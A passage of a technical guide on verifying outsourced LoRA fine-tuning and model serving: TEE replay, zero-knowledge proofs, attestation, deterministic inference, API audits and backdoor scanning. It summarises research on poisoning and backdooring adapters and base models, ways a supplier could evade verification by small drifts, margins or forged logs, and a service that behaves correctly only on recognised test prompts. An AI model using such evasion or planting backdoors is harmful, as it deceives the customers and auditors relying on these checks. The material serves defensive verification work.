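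To see whether such slack is dangerous, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or make the model get a chosen example wrong. These changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in their replayed blocks. They also tried two published backdoor methods, which edit four layers of the model directly. Replaying the affected blocks in the TEE clearly revealed both.

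That is reassuring about a single large edit. But each replay starts from the supplier's recorded weights, so the error allowance resets for each block of steps. A supplier could push the weights slightly in the same direction in each of the 125 blocks. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it compares the whole change an attack needs with the error in one block. Checking many blocks doesn't help, because all of them would pass.

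A TEE on the same type of GPU could remove the problem, because a deterministic replay there can be exact. AFTUNE uses CPUs because TEEs are widely available on them, while support on GPUs and other accelerators is inconsistent.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of LoRA training

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone did a computation correctly, and reveals nothing about its private inputs. The customer doesn't have to trust any chip. In Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, the method first reached LoRA training of large language models; the system has since taken the name VeriLoRA. The supplier commits to the base weights, the adapter and the training data, and then proves for each step that the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to the adapter are correct. (Another system with nearly the same name proves only that a secret adapter works with a given base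 model, which tells the customer nothing about its training.)

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. Suppose the supplier claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a list r of random numbers and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the test about 50 million. A wrong C passes only if the error cancels out when C is multiplied by r. VeriLoRA uses a related test, the sumcheck protocol, which turns the matrices into polynomials and compares them at a random point, so the verifier never needs to see the matrices. VeriLoRA draws its random numbers from about 2²⁵⁴ possibilities, which makes it practically impossible for a wrong result to pass by chance.

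Some functions in a language model can't be computed with only addition and multiplication, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. For these, VeriLoRA uses public tables of 65,536 entries that list inputs with their correct outputs, and the supplier proves that each pair it used is in the table. To cover a wider range of inputs for exponentials, VeriLoRA splits each input into five digits, looks up each digit separately and multiplies the results, since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

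Liao and colleagues tested six models on a single A100, with one training example per step:

| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | OPT, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a step | 122 s | 249 s |
| Making the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Checking the proof | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |

The insurer's 8-billion-parameter model lies between these two. If the test examples were as long as the insurer's letters, proving the training on all 16,000 letters would take 23 to 46 days on one A100, or two to three times as long if the supplier had to redo all the commitments for each letter. VeriLoRA's procedure covers only adapters on the value matrices, but the example adapter also corrects the query matrices.

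If each letter had its own proof, the insurer would also need 8 to 17 hours to check all the proofs, compared with about 45 minutes to repeat the training on an H100. The proofs make sense only for someone who can't get the weights or the data.

### Which computation the proof covers

These proof systems do exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the supplier must first convert the model's numbers to *fixed point*, with a set number of digits after the point. With 14 binary digits, for example, the smallest step is 1/16,384, and a learning rate of 0.0002 rounds to 3/16,384, or about 0.00018. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from what a GPU does in bfloat16 or float32. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for proving a model's answers but not for proving training, where the aim is to show that a particular sequence of GPU operations took place.

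For an adapter, I think the usefulness of a fixed-point training proof depends on which file the supplier delivers. If the supplier delivers an adapter trained on a GPU in the usual way and then proves a fixed-point version of the training, the two runs will produce different weights, and the proof won't cover the delivered adapter. If it delivers the fixed-point adapter, the proof does cover the delivered file, and the customer has little reason to mind that an ordinary GPU run would not have produced it. The customer should check that the proof's final commitment matches the file or service it is paying for, and should run its acceptance test on that version.

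*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports far less overhead. On a server with several GPUs, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, so 1,000 steps would take less than nine hours at either rank. The system combines all the step proofs into one proof of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in about 0.2 seconds. The trained model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2 to 3% higher than that of a model trained normally.

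These figures are hard to use because the paper doesn't name the base model, its size or the proof system. With the paper's standard batch of 64 sequences, 16.8 seconds a step works out at about a quarter of a second per sequence. That is more than 400 times faster than VeriLoRA on a 3-billion-parameter model. Using several GPUs explains only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from a much smaller model or a better proof system, and a customer can't tell which.

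The acceptance rule is also worrying. To allow for approximations, the proof accepts an updated value if it is within a margin of the expected one. This margin is at least as large as the permitted error in softmax, which is 0.003 by default. In the example, AdamW changes a value at each step by roughly the learning rate, which is at most 0.0002. Taken literally, the rule would therefore accept a step that left the adapter unchanged. In the paper's tests, altering the learning rate or another declared setting did make proofs fail, but a supplier could leave the settings alone and cheat within the margin.

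### Proving what the GPU really computed

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the actual bfloat16 computation. The developer trains deterministically and publishes Merkle roots at every step for six sets of numbers in each layer, such as its input and output. An auditor later picks a step. The developer repeats it on a GPU and feeds the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove it ran another program correctly. The virtual machine checks that the results match the published roots, then recalculates a random sample of them under the GPU's own number formats. This proof should take much less computation than one that repeats the whole step.

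The proposal estimates that this would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training a large model, mostly to make the training deterministic. Earlier analyses put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times. But the new figure is for a system that doesn't exist yet. The proposal lists thirteen open problems and allows about 36 months for a first deployable version, or until mid-2029.

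It is also a design for pretraining on large clusters, and one part of it doesn't work for a small adapter. Since the developer makes all the commitments itself, it could invent a consistent set for a run that never happened. To prevent this, the auditor records the traffic between servers as independent evidence. Training on a single GPU produces no such traffic, so the insurer would need another source of independent evidence.

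### Proofs that the change stays within a limit

Proving how much a model differs from its base takes much less computation than proving how it was trained. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) introduces Succinct Model Difference Proofs, which show that the difference between two secret sets of weights stays below an agreed limit on rank, overall size or number of changed values.

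The limit on rank fits LoRA best. The supplier encodes the difference between the new and old matrix, Δ, as a polynomial in two variables:

P(x, y) = Σ Δᵢⱼ xⁱ yʲ

If Δ has rank 16 or less, P is a sum of at most 16 products, each a polynomial in x times a polynomial in y. The supplier commits to those polynomials, and the verifier tests the equation at a random point. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a proof covering all the layers took 8.2 minutes to generate on an A100. The proof was 3.8 MB and took 0.31 seconds to check.

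The limit on size looks less dependable. The test adds up all the changes with random signs and compares the total with a threshold. Under the paper's formula, a test with 1,000 such totals and an error rate of one in a billion has a threshold about 7.5 times the permitted size. A change 10% over the limit would typically give totals near 1.1 times the permitted size, so it would almost always pass. Yet Shang and Chen report that the test almost always rejects such changes, and a customer who wants to rely on it should ask how it does so.

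The insurer wouldn't need these proofs for an adapter it has received, because it can read the rank from the file. They are useful when a supplier merges the adapter into a secret model and the customer wants to know that nothing else changed. They don't show what the adapter learned. An adapter trained on another client's letters has the same rank, and so does one with a backdoor that fits within rank 16. Shang and Chen cite research suggesting that backdoors tend to need larger or higher-rank changes, but they say their proofs limit the weights and don't certify behaviour.

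### Planted phrases

A customer who can only send requests to the service can still test whether the model learned anything from the training data. Jin and colleagues briefly describe vTune, in which the customer adds a few training examples that teach the model a harmless backdoor, then checks whether the finished model has it. The insurer might add some letters in which an unusual phrase always gets the same unusual reply.

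The evidence is statistical. If the base model would give that reply by chance once in 1,000 attempts, and the service gives it in at least five of ten, the probability of a coincidence is about

C(10, 5) × 0.001⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹³

or one in four trillion. The test needs no cooperation from the supplier and hardly any computation.

This check proves very little, though. According to Jin and colleagues, it catches only a supplier who skips the fine-tuning and serves the base model. A supplier who stopped at step 600 would probably have taught the model the phrase by then, and fifty extra letters wouldn't stop it from working. The phrase also stays in the adapter, so anyone who discovers it can trigger the reply. The test still seems worthwhile as a quick check before paying an invoice, as long as the planted reply could do no damage in a real letter.

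### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, before most of these methods appeared. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of these checkpoints and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. They hoped that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

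Other researchers then found forgeries that take less computation. A forger who already has the finished weights can invent checkpoints that lead to them, along with training examples that keep each recorded update within the tolerance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also objects that trainers can manipulate the logs or select convenient parts. Committing to the inputs before training prevents most of this, and AFTUNE benefits similarly from using the customer's own data and a base model whose hash the supplier has already published.

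Proof-of-learning also doesn't help a customer if the supplier withholds the weights, because the verifier needs both the weights and the data. A verifier who has both can usually do a full rebuild instead when the adapter is as small as the insurer's.

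## Confirming that the running service uses the verified adapter

Even if the insurer has rebuilt its adapter and the hashes match, the adapter can still be changed or left out at several points between the signed folder and the finished letters that staff get from the server.

| Step | What can go wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A wrong or damaged file | The signature check |
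| Loading | Another base model, α or chat template | Comparison with the signed files |
| Merging into the base weights | Rounding alters the correction, or the operator merges another adapter | Repeating the merge |
| Conversion to lower precision | Part of the correction disappears | Repeating the conversion and the acceptance test |
| Choosing an adapter for each request | The request goes to another client's adapter, or to none | A record of the adapter behind each answer |
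| Later updates | An old version comes back, or a new one arrives unannounced | A version check and a log of changes |

### Merging and rounding produce a new file

Operators who merge an adapter add its correction to the base weights once and save the result. Between 0.5 and 0.50390625, bfloat16 has no other values, so the sum often has to round:

| Base weight | Correction | Exact sum | Saved in bfloat16 | Correction that survives |
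|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.503 | 0.50390625 | 0.0039 |
| 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.126 | 0.1259765625 | 0.00098 |

The first correction disappears, and the second becomes 30% larger. If the operator then converts the weights to 4-bit numbers in steps of 0.1, the two weights near 0.5 become 0.5 and the third becomes 0.1. The unadapted base weights would round to the same numbers, so all three corrections are lost. In a full matrix, some corrections survive because they push a weight across a rounding boundary, but the converted model may still write noticeably different letters from the one the insurer tested.

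A server that keeps the adapter separate avoids this rounding. It runs each input through the base matrix and the adapter, then adds the two outputs. But if it stores the base model in 4 bits, it still isn't using the base model from the build record.

A merged or converted file therefore needs its own build step, hash and signature. The build record should contain the hashes of the base model and adapter, the script, the number formats and the order of the steps. An Internet-Draft (a proposal for an internet standard) by Sharif covers signing both full-precision and quantized weights. It cites research in which attackers planted harmful weights in quantized models with an 88.7% success rate, and the models still passed standard security checks.

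The insurer can repeat the merge for the example adapter in seconds on an ordinary processor, since it takes about 11 billion multiplications. If the script works in float64 and rounds only when saving, the intermediate sums will rarely need rounding, so different machines should produce the same file.

### Checks when the customer runs the model

If the insurer runs the model itself, a short script can check everything each time the server starts:

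1. It verifies the signature on the model profile, requiring the supplier's exact identity and the approved version.
2. It hashes the base model and compares every file with `base_model.json`.
3. It compares the settings in use with the signed ones, including α, the number format and the chat template. A start-up option can override a signed file without changing it.
4. It loads the files from storage that the server can't write to. Otherwise someone could replace the adapter between the check and the loading.
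5. It logs the time, the adapter's hash, the name under which the server offers it, and who made the change. This log belongs on another machine.

These checks don't show that the server applies the adapter to a particular request. On many servers, each request must name the adapter, and a request that names only the base model runs without one. The insurer can send a fixed test prompt at start-up and compare the probabilities of the first few words with those from its acceptance test. It should also save the adapter's hash with every letter.

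### Fixed and changeable lists of adapters

Some servers can add and remove adapters while they run. AMD's *LoRA Adapters*, part of the documentation for its AIM Engine serving software, describes a static and a dynamic mode. The operator chooses one at start-up and can't switch later.

| | Static (the default) | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the list of adapters | Impossible after the service is created | Possible at any time |
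| Adding an adapter | Requires a new service | The server loads it without a restart |
| Removing an adapter's files | The server keeps the adapter in memory until it restarts | The server can unload it while running |
| When the insurer has to check | At start-up | At start-up and after every change |

In both modes, a separate job downloads and checks each adapter, then moves it into the service's folder in a single operation. The server has read-only access to this folder, limited to the adapters on its own list. AIM Engine also rejects an adapter that declares a different base model, but it checks this by comparing references and addresses, so the insurer still has to compare hashes.

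The status display shows whether an adapter is waiting, downloading or downloaded, but not yet whether the server has loaded it. A "downloaded" status therefore means that the adapter is on disk, and isn't evidence that the server is using it to answer requests. A service can also count as ready while its adapters are still downloading.

For a single adapter that changes a few times a year, the static mode is the better choice. Each new version then needs a new service, which runs the start-up checks again.

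### Remote attestation when the supplier runs the model

If the supplier runs the service, the insurer can't inspect the server's disk or start-up script. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes three parties in this situation: the model's owner, the data's owner, and the company that provides the computers. A company that fine-tuned someone else's base model can count as the model's owner. In the example, the supplier owns the adapter, the insurer owns the claims data, and the server may belong to a cloud company.

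With remote attestation, the insurer can check the server from outside. The server needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers the GPU as well as the main processor. The exchange could work like this:

1. The supplier gives the insurer the serving program, and the insurer works out its *measurement*, the hash that the processor should report for it.
2. The server starts. The processor measures the firmware, the operating system and the serving program, and the GPU provides signed evidence about itself.
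3. The serving program hashes the base model and the model profile as it loads them. It has to do this itself, because the processor's start-up measurement doesn't cover files that the program loads later.
4. The program creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE.
5. The insurer's software sends a random number that it has never used before.
6. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the value H(random number ‖ new public key ‖ adapter's hash). It signs with a key that its maker vouches for.
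7. The insurer's software checks the signature and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked the key. It then compares the measurement with the expected one and recalculates the value from the adapter hash it approved.
8. It encrypts its requests with the new public key, so only the program in that TEE can read them.

The random number stops the supplier from sending an old report. The public key ties the report to the insurer's connection. Without the key, the supplier could pass on a genuine report from a protected server while an ordinary server with another adapter wrote the letters.

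Someone also has to read the serving program, because a program that can load new adapters on request could load one after the insurer's check. The program should therefore either keep a fixed list of adapters or produce a new report after every change.

An Internet-Draft published through the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, notes that attestation typically describes a server at one point in time. It proposes a signed receipt for each answer, linking the model's identity, hashes of the request and response, and the server's state. The insurer could file the receipt with the letter in case a policyholder disputes the letter years later. The draft is only a proposal and expires in January 2027 unless somebody renews it.

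### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard released in September 2026, uses a similar exchange, but mainly to protect the supplier. It comes from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems inside TEEs. As Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, WCM is for suppliers whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's server proves that it meets agreed conditions.

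The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved serving programs. The model's builder signs the manifest, as does the custodian, who runs the service that releases the decryption key. The server must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the server must stop answering and erase the key.

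WCM controls which server can decrypt the weights, but it doesn't prove which adapter produced a given answer. The insurer would still need its own check, such as the exchange above. The manifest could help with that check because it identifies the weights and program the supplier approved.

The public demonstration runs the key service and the server as one ordinary Python program without protected hardware, using synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's test, the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, which shows that the decision logic works. The 91 public test cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but a customer should repeat the test on the machine it plans to use.

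Pogorelec also mentions a general problem with attestation. If an attacker has physically extracted a chip's signing key, the customer can't distinguish the attacker's signatures from genuine ones.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

The insurer has its own copy of the base model and adapter, so it could also repeat some requests and compare the answers. On an ordinary server, the answers can differ even if the supplier is honest.

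Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

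The cause was the batch size, the number of requests that the server happened to process together. Atomic additions weren't responsible, because producing an answer typically involves none. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's processing units can add up whole sums. Some units would be idle with a small batch, so the matrix library may split each sum among several of them. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which is sometimes enough to change which of two nearly tied words the model picks.

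A *batch-invariant* kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix products, the simplest solution is to use one routine for all sizes, which reduced speed by about 20% in the laboratory's tests. Attention is harder, because the server often has to split its long sums to keep the GPU busy. A standard routine might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and two pieces of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the piece size at 256 tokens, so it always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

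With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 shorter answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses the same approach, in 50 trials with shared opening text of different lengths. The ordinary server gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic one always gave a single output. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so an answer can be repeatable even when sampling is random.

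### Exact checks without slowing the server

The supplier may not have to accept a slower server. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The paper won a Best Paper award at a workshop on technical AI governance at the ICML 2026 conference, according to MIRI, the research institute where Cankaya works. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as five things stayed the same:

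- the GPU model;
- the exact weights in the form the server uses, including any quantization;
- the way the server divides the model among GPUs;
- the software versions and any custom kernels;
- the batch size at each step.

Normally only the batch size changes while the server runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. If the server mixes reading new requests with writing answers, it also has to record each request's stage and length. The text of the other requests never affected the result, so the supplier can give the insurer the batch sizes without revealing anything other clients wrote.

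The exceptions were some quantized models, whose conversion routines used atomic additions. Switching one quantized version of Qwen3-8B to another routine made its answers repeatable. A server that applies separate adapters runs extra routines for them, which the supplier should test in the same way.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's results on an ordinary processor. Unlike *Hawkeye*, which handles only matrix products, it also reproduces NVIDIA's approximations of functions such as exponentials, using tables of the chips' outputs for every possible input. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, its results matched those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 bit for bit. In one test of the attention calculation at a length of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million numbers compared were identical. The program also handled a complete pass through the model.

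The insurer therefore may not need the supplier's type of GPU to check an answer. But the program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. On H100s it can also fail for texts under about 250 tokens, because NVIDIA's library sometimes uses a routine that Cankaya hasn't reproduced. The program doesn't cover the backward pass, so it can't replace a GPU for rebuilding an adapter.

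Comparing only the output text is a weak check because slightly different weights often produce the same words. Cankaya suggests that the server also save a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token. These activations depend on the whole calculation, so even a small change to the adapter will almost certainly change the hash. Merging the adapter into the base model will also change the hash, so the supplier has to declare whether the adapter is merged or separate.

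The insurer only has to check a random sample. If 1% of the letters come from the wrong adapter, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, almost regardless of how many letters the service writes. As with sampled training blocks, the supplier has to save the hashes before it learns which letters the insurer will check.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a looser check for when the customer can't reproduce the server's arithmetic exactly. The customer runs a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and measures how far the service's tokens differ from those the copy predicts. The method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or within two when the service also returned compressed fingerprints of the model's activations. As with rebuilding the adapter, an exact check is preferable where it works.

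### Lightweight proofs of inference

A customer without a copy of the weights can't check answers by recomputing them. The supplier could send a zero-knowledge proof, but generating one takes minutes per answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much faster spot check.

The supplier publishes a Merkle root of the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a Merkle root of all the intermediate numbers in the calculation. The customer picks a number in the output layer at random, and the supplier reveals that number, the numbers it depends on and the weights between them. The customer checks the sum, picks one of the revealed inputs at random, and repeats the check layer by layer back to its own request. AFTUNE uses the same principle for training, with blocks in place of single numbers.

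The table compares this method with zkLLM, a system for full zero-knowledge proofs, on Llama-2-7B:

| | Spot check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's time | 5.8 ms to commit, plus a little to open the entries | 388 s |
| Customer's time | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |
| Size | 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

Anchuri and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which is fine-tuned from it. The two models' internal numbers differed in all 32 blocks, by about 0.01 in the first and 0.27 in the last. This suggests the method can catch a supplier who serves the base model without its fine-tuning. But the chat version's weights differed from the base model's by about 5% on average, and a small adapter may produce smaller differences in the internal numbers.

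The guarantee is much weaker than zkLLM's. If a supplier falsifies a single number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. The researchers tried several ways of forging the intermediate numbers and none succeeded, but they leave protecting language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. The check also reveals some of the weights, so a supplier that wants to keep its adapter secret would have to add a zero-knowledge proof for the revealed path.

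### What a web interface can reveal

Without any of this help from the supplier, the insurer can only send requests and examine the replies. The results depend on whether the insurer has a copy of the model it is paying for.

*API-TAIL* (2026) is for customers who do. It looks for a supplier who secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The customer scores each reply under its own copy:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

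The surprise is higher when the reply contains words to which the model assigns low probability. An honest supplier may use a hidden instruction or an unusual temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words), and either one shifts all the scores together. The test therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the replies that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds what an honest supplier's settings would produce.

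On 26 services that the study treated as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, when a supplier replaced 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time using 200 requests. The test cost less than $0.16 in requests and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. However, in one setting the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The test never detected this substitute when it supplied 10% of the replies, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied 25%. For the insurer, last year's adapter on the same base model might be just as hard to detect.

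Quantization can be equally hard to spot. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three tests reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that a quantized model, or a service that randomly sends some requests to a substitute model, can score close to the original on standard benchmarks, and that an undisclosed temperature setting can explain a small drop in score.

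A customer without the weights can still watch for changes to the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Averaging these probabilities over several requests revealed changes as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned probabilities. Changes made with LoRA were also hard to detect with every method they tested.

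For the other services, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. The customer looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply, by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different replies. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, so the customer sends these prompts again later and compares the replies. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

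Both methods detect only changes since the first measurement, so they will miss a wrong adapter that the service has used from the start. A detected change may also have a harmless cause, such as a new GPU or software version, so the customer has to ask the supplier what happened.

No test of this kind can rule out a backdoor whose trigger the customer never sends. A supplier may also recognise test prompts and use the correct adapter only for those, so the insurer should score letters its staff have already received instead of sending special requests.

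## What a matching rebuild does not prove

Suppose the insurer has repeated all 1,000 steps and its adapter has the same hash as the signed one. The insurer then knows that this code, run on this base model and these letters with these settings, software and type of GPU, produces exactly these bits. The match rules out an undeclared letter or a later edit to the weights.

A matching rebuild is evidence of where the adapter came from. Showing that the adapter is safe to use requires separate evidence, although people may take a match to show that too.

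### Poisoned letters rebuild perfectly

Training data is *poisoned* if somebody has planted examples in it to teach the model something harmful, often a backdoor. If the declared 16,000 letters include poisoned examples, both runs train on them and both adapters contain the same backdoor.

A few poisoned training examples can backdoor an adapter. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones (about 4% of the total), a trigger phrase made the adapter classify every malicious test prompt as harmless. Without the phrase, its accuracy stayed at about 95%, close to a clean adapter's. On the 7-billion-parameter version, 15 poisoned examples were enough.

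The insurer can't count on thousands of good letters to dilute a few bad ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

The insurer shouldn't treat 25 as a threshold, though. Lelle's training made more than five passes through the data, while the insurer's makes one. Lelle's adapters also changed all the large matrices in each layer, not just the query and value matrices.

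The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the adapter is used for. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoored adapters for five open models. The models behaved normally on every other task tested, but inserted potentially malicious code whenever they edited the Linux kernel. The insurer's adapter only writes letters, so a backdoored version might write an acceptance letter for any claim containing a certain phrase.

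### Scanning the finished adapter

Lelle also tested two ways of finding the backdoor without the training data. The first puts phrases in front of malicious prompts and checks whether any phrase lets unusually many through. Lelle tried it on 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. It caught all 30 poisoned adapters when some phrases resembled the trigger, and 25 or 26 when none did, depending on the statistic used.

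There could not have been any false alarms, because Lelle had set the threshold just high enough to clear those same four clean adapters. A second trigger was made mostly of common words, and the list contained no phrases similar to it. For that trigger, one statistic couldn't separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, but the other clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters.

The second method uses only the weights and measures how the size of the adapter's correction varies from matrix to matrix. It separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

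*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports better results from a larger test of 500 Llama 3.2 3B adapters, 100 of them poisoned. Its detector, which also reads only the weights, was 97% accurate, with a false alarm rate under 2%. If those rates apply to the whole set, the detector made about 15 errors, and fewer than 8 were false alarms, so it must have missed about 7 or more of the 100 poisoned adapters.

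Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. If one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, a 2% false-alarm rate means about 20 false alarms for each real backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so a customer should ask for the rates of false alarms and missed backdoors, measured on adapters with the same base model and rank as the customer's.

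A rebuild can make these scanners more useful. They need clean adapters for comparison, and the insurer can train these on letters it has checked, using different seeds, for a few dollars each. It could then set a threshold for its own base model and adapter rank instead of borrowing one.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by testing or inspecting the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for certain kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In one construction, the attacker must use the agreed algorithm and data and controls only the random numbers. Even someone with the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor, and a rebuild with the same random numbers would match.

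That construction applies to a particular kind of learning from random features and doesn't carry over directly to LoRA. But it is another reason for the insurer to choose the seed itself and check that the starting values in matrix A come from that seed.

### The base model stays unexamined

The hash of the base model shows that both runs used the same 16 GB of weights, but not what the base model learned in training.

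Souly and colleagues also trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, although 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor only made the model write gibberish, and the researchers didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, so the insurer shouldn't expect 1,000 steps on claims letters to remove one.

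An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without training anything. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, which does this through small changes to a finished model. Editing as few as six neurons can be enough, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). A rebuild would reveal such an edit if it were made to the adapter, but not if it were made to the base model before training, because the original run and the rebuild would both start from the edited weights and produce matching adapters. Checking the base model against its publisher's hashes would catch that edit, unless the publisher made it.

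Microsoft has also built a scanner for poisoned models. The Hacker News (2026) lists the three signs it relies on:

- The model's attention fixes on the trigger in isolation, and its output becomes much less random.
- The model tends to leak its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
- Incomplete or approximate versions of the trigger also work.

According to AI News, the method focuses on fixed triggers and can't repair a model, so the main remedy is to discard the model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activations in a chosen direction. When they didn't know the trigger, this worked no better than pushing in random directions. If the insurer finds a backdoor in its base model, it will probably need a different base model, and therefore a new adapter.

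### Files that training doesn't produce

The insurer copies three of the five signed files from the delivery, so those three will match no matter what they contain. One of them, `serving.json`, holds the chat template.

Attackers have already used chat templates. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program at the end of the model file to control the victim's computer, and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program.

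In the insurer's case, extra bytes in the adapter's weights file would prevent a match, because the rebuilt file wouldn't have them. A malicious template would go undetected unless somebody read it, but templates are usually short enough to read easily.

### Tools that both sides share

The supplier and the insurer use the same container and the same type of chip. If one of these changes the weights in the same way each time, the two adapters will still match. Ken Thompson described the classic version of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. Thompson showed how to hide a backdoor in a compiler:

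1. Change the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile and install this compiler, then remove both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but compiling it with the installed compiler still produces an infected compiler. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) demonstrates the attack. Repeating the build doesn't reveal the infection, because everyone who uses the infected compiler gets the same infected bits. Thompson adds that the attack could also target a chip's microcode, the low-level instructions built into the hardware, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015). For the insurer, the equivalent would be a GPU library that detects fine-tuning and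 slightly alters the weights.

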